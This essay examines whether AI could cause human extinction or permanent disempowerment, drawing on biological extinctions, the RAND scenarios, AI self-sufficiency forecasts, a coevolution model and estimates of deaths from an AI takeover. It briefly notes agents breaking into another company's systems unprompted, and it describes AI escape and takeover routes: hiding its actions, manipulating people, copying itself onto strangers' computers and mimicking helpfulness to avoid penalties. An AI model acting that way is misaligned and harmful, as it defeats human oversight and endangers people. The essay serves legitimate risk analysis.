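People own the AIs, whereas a native bird has no claim on the snake that displaces it. If people continue to own them, the income that AIs produce will belong to people, however little those people work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution could keep people prosperous for a time. But many people own very little, and owners who delegate every decision to AIs may lose control even if they keep the income.

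The law also offers people some protection, since it can forbid AIs to own property, and courts can enforce people's claims to land, pensions and benefits. No native species has had similar protection. But laws work only while someone enforces them, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights before. In the past, governments that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed because they relied on those people, but a government that relied on AIs instead might survive.

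The third objection relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks. If its owner instead trades the person five reports for each meal, the owner gives up only five, and the person gets five reports for an hour of cooking rather than the one they could have written in that time.

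This shows that people could still find something worth doing, but not that it would pay enough to live on. Suppose an extra AI costs a dollar an hour to run and cooks ten meals in that time. Each meal then costs ten cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that to cook one. A person who cooks one meal an hour earns at most ten cents an hour. Comparative advantage protects human wages only while AIs are scarce or expensive, or while people prefer to buy some things from other people. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar result with a simplified model in which wages rise at first, as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before AI can do every task.

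Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios more broadly for treating technology as the force that drives society and including only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that they show people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in reality people organise, resist and change course. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that AI would weaken several means of resistance at once. But they say much less about how far resistance could slow the process, and Jedlička is right that this makes their scenario look more inevitable than it is.

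Resistance would not necessarily make the transition safe. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could set off major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

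## How humans differ from the species that died out

People can organise against a danger from AI, which moa could not do against their hunters. People also build AI systems and supply everything the systems run on. In 2023 the AI researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar used differences like these to argue in *Noema* magazine that AI is very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

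### The argument that AI has no route to extinction

Richards and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, and cite the land plants of the Devonian as a counterexample. They argue that one species exterminates another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or other conditions the other species needs. They think none of these applies to current AI. AI does not compete with people for electricity and chips, because people provide them. It cannot physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build.

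Richards and colleagues accept that this could change. An AI might have reason to kill people if machines did all the mining, shipping, construction and chip-making, and it could kill huge numbers if a government gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. They call such developments checkpoints because people would see them coming and could intervene. They conclude that extinction by AI should not be a global priority, since prioritizing it would draw attention and money away from existing harms such as mass surveillance.

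Their list of routes to extinction leaves out disease, which devastated the world's frogs. An AI could contribute to a pandemic without hunting anyone. Even a complete list would cover only the ways extinctions have happened before.

The argument also describes AI at the time of writing, but people who fear extinction mostly worry about later systems. A critic of the essay replied that AI depends on people only for now, and that countries have reason to give it more control over infrastructure to get ahead of their rivals. The checkpoints are meant to address this worry, but they help only if people are willing to stop. If each step of automation saves some company money, the process could be as hard to reverse as the Nile perch fishery.

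Richards and colleagues consider the objection that an AI could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend teaching people to resist manipulation, as companies already train employees to resist phishing emails. But phishing still works on many people who have had the training, and an AI with money could hire people instead of manipulating them.

The essay also argues that a superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needs people and try to preserve them, much as people need the plants that make oxygen. This protects people only from an AI that understands its situation and acts to keep itself going. A less capable system might destroy what it depends on without realising it. The argument is therefore weakest for unintelligent killers, yet the essay uses one to show that intelligence does not decide who survives.

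Some of the essay's premises are now outdated. In 2023 Richards and colleagues could describe AI models as easily fooled and prone to errors of logic, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and agents have broken into another company's systems without being told to. The claim that robotics lags far behind AI is less outdated, though companies now make thousands of humanoid robots. The central premise still holds, because people still build and run the power stations, chip factories and data centres.

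### Numbers, distance and learning

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews what it would take to drive humans extinct. A catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every kind of environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail either to learn about the threat or to respond to it in time.

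Unlike most of the recent victims in the biological cases, humans live on every continent, and the formula that made many introduced species dangerous works in their favour here. If each of n isolated communities has a chance q of surviving a disaster, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose there are 1,000 such communities and each has only a 1 percent chance of surviving. The chance that all of them die is then about 1 in 23,000. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of surviving, the chance that all of them die rises to 37 percent. This calculation assumes that the communities' fates are independent, which would not be true if the disaster changed the whole atmosphere or if something went looking for the survivors.

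Humanity's record also offers only limited reassurance. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural threats have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. But the genus survived even though the Neanderthals, who belonged to it, died out. The estimate also leaves out threats that people create, and it may miss ways in which modern societies are more fragile than bands of hunter-gatherers.

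Humans can change their behaviour much faster than a frog or a moa can evolve a defence. During an epidemic, people can cut their contacts with each other, which frogs at a breeding pond cannot do. In the earlier example of an epidemic in which every infection kills, about 6 percent of the population escapes if the first case infects three others. If people halve their contacts, so that the first case infects 1.5 others on average, about 42 percent escape. If they cut contacts by more than two-thirds, the outbreak fades away.

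People have to notice a danger before they can respond to it, however, and they were slow to notice both the snake on Guam and the frog fungus. Intelligence also did not protect the people of the Americas from European diseases, which killed an estimated 90 percent of them. An AI could learn too, so people could not count on being the only ones adapting.

### Smallpox and the pests that people failed to remove

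The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence that people can act together against a biological threat. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after a campaign in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite the Cold War. But smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated, was an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, so it could not persist in other animals. Its rash made cases easy to find, and the vaccine gave long protection. Even so, eradication came almost two centuries after the first vaccine.

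People have had much less success against animals that hide well and breed in the wild, such as the brown tree snake on Guam. Rats still live in most of the world's cities, although people have fought them for centuries. Hardly anyone profits from rats, so the failure can't be due to people wanting to keep them. Rats breed quickly, live largely out of sight and eat what people throw away.

A rogue AI that had copied itself onto strangers' computers would be more like the rats than smallpox, because any hidden copy could start the spread again. But it would need powerful processors, which are much scarcer than the food scraps that rats live on.

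This comparison sets a high standard, because people can survive a threat without eradicating it, as they have with rats for thousands of years. The record is a reason to doubt that people could eliminate a widespread AI, but it is not evidence that they would die out if they failed.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, Lathrop and Moon, studied whether AI could kill off humans despite their numbers and how widely they are spread. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try.

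They examined three threats:

- Nuclear war: they found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too widely scattered, and even the resulting nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- Pandemics: they could not rule out extinction. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill them separately.
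- Climate change: ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. Deliberate mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Their standard is very hard for a disease to meet. An infection that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 8,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent.

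The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report, which calls the scenario "a true extinction threat," though the researchers were unsure what part AI would play. They also warn that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

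Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity. It would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability both to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits, and recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving monitoring for pandemics.

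The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three methods researchers had thought of. It added that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control this way could exterminate people later, by any means and at any speed.

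Rotterdam is a weak guide to the number of deaths a takeover would require, because the Dutch also faced an invading army and could expect to survive surrender. But the order of events does matter, because isolated survivors are a serious obstacle to an AI that attacks a working civilisation and a much smaller one to an AI that already governs it. The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. If an AI controlled every country, there would be no outside power left to defeat it.

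The study also barely covers extinction as a side effect. Vermeer concludes that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, but snakes and fungi have driven species extinct without intending to. His conclusion is reasonable for weapons and disease, because people are far harder to wipe out by accident than a bird on one island. It does not cover an AI-run industry that kept growing until it had used up or ruined what people need to live. That would require machines that could run an industry without people.

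### The people who keep AI running

At present, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. AI Impacts argues that this would be suicide for the AI, because people run the power plants that supply the electricity grid. Someone also has to repair or replace cables, cooling systems and chips as they wear out.

In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, proposed a test in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence for when this protection would end. The test is whether an AI population is self-sufficient, meaning it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, mine raw materials, and manufacture chips and robots. Cotra thinks this is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate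 their own production.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate that forecast. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. He bases this partly on delivery robots, which six years ago seemed ready to spread everywhere but still have not.

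They disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks that the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can heal, while a robot may need frequent repairs. A simple calculation shows how much durability matters. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year:

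| How long each robot lasts | Years until 10 million are working | Years until 100 million are working |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 10 | 14 |
| One year | 11 | 15 |
| One week | 17 | 20 |

Even very fragile robots would delay self-sufficiency by only six or seven years if output kept doubling, but it probably wouldn't, because few customers would buy a robot that breaks every week. Lee expects companies to choose cheaper, specialised machines that do up to 99 percent of a job and to hire people for the rest.

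That last 1 percent could protect people for a long time, because the tasks are scattered around the world, from mines in Chile to telephone poles. Some also depend on tacit knowledge, skills that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that AI could learn such skills in training or by trial and error.

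Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Twenty million would be a quarter of 1 percent of humanity, although those workers in turn depend on farmers, doctors and many others. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce or pay enough of them to keep itself running. AI's dependence on people therefore protects them much better against extinction than against a catastrophe that spares the workers it needs.

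Cotra wants researchers to measure how many people the AI industry needs and track how that number falls. These measurements would let people monitor the checkpoints in the *Noema* essay. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three other indicators of risk, derived from models of populations and ecosystems.

### When dependence leads to mutual benefit

The idea that machines would treat people well because they need them goes back at least to the writer Samuel Butler in 1863. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to study when natural selection would produce that result.

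In the model, families of AI systems compete. Copies in the same family share software and equipment, so a single failure can disable them all, and they then rely at least partly on people to restore them. Each copy can put all its resources into multiplying or use some to help people. Helping slows a family's growth in normal times, but it improves the family's chance of being restored after a failure if people prefer to restore the systems that helped them.

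Dependence alone is not enough. If helpful AI makes people richer and they then support every AI equally, the helpful family bears the cost and its selfish rivals share the reward. When restoration is the only reward people offer, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use, and c is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s, which is above one-half, and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. The last term, h, is the AI's ability to recover by itself, as a proportion of the help people can give. If the result is below zero, selection favours no helpful behaviour.

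If p is 5 percent and c is 10 percent, the formula gives:

| Chance that people restore a helpful copy | AI's own ability to recover, compared with human help | Helpful behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | None | 38 percent |
| 75 percent | None | 2.5 percent |
| 100 percent | 25 percent | 26 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent | 2.5 percent |
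| 100 percent | 53 percent or more | None |

In this example, the incentive to help disappears when AI can recover only about half as well alone as with people's help. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology, because more copies have to share the same amount of human help and each gains less by earning it.

Even if some AI behaviour is helpful, it may not be enough for people to survive. In the model, helpful AI makes the human population grow, selfish AI makes it shrink, and both effects increase as AI becomes more common. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, in which people needed at least 32 percent of AI behaviour to be helpful. The simulations differed only in when failures occurred, and humanity began lasting growth within ten generations in just 52 percent of them. Early failures could help people by slowing the AI population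 before it did much harm.

If AI cannot recover from failures without people, people do not die out. As the human population shrinks, failures destroy more of the AI and its harmful effects weaken. Prey is safer for the same reason when its predator has nothing else to eat, because the predator declines as the prey becomes scarce. An AI that can repair itself can keep doing harm as the human population shrinks, just as the snakes on Guam could keep killing scarce birds because they also had lizards to eat.

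People also have to keep rewarding helpful AIs. Too few people may check which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort and those who skip it still get much of the benefit. Punishing selfish AIs can also backfire. In one example where inspectors misjudge a tenth of the AIs, a penalty favours real helpfulness only if it cuts growth by between about 12 and 56 percent. Harsher penalties favour AIs that merely look helpful, because they avoid the punishments that genuinely helpful ones sometimes receive by mistake.

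The model is more useful for its logic than for prediction. Lo and Zhao assume how AI affects human population growth rather than deriving it from factors such as food or wages. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, and nobody has measured most of the quantities involved. Selection was also slow in three cases they simulated, where AI behaviour typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to settle near the level that selection favoured. An AI that plans, or a company that redesigned its systems, could change the outcome much sooner.

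### Death, survival and loss of control

Humanity's large population protects it much better against extinction than against mass death. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, though other researchers expect a milder effect on the climate. Under that estimate, about 3 billion people would remain, so the species would be nowhere near extinction.

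A large population also offers little protection against disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. This could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous, and even while elected governments kept their formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues note that rapid economic growth could hide this loss of influence. An AI that depended on human workers could still control them, as people control the cattle they depend on for milk.

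An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if AIs seized power, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25 percent. He attributes 15 percentage points of that chance to industrial expansion that destroys what people need to live, 5 to killing during or soon after the takeover, and 4 to AIs that actively want people dead.

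Greenblatt thinks extinction is less likely than survival because keeping people alive would require so little of a powerful AI. It would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a year, and might delay it by less than a month. Even a slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough, unless rival AIs were racing each other and none could risk the delay. People have saved species such as the Guam kingfisher for similar reasons.

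These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. One reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If that reader is right, extinction would be the likely result of a takeover, because Greenblatt reasons that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would eventually kill everyone.
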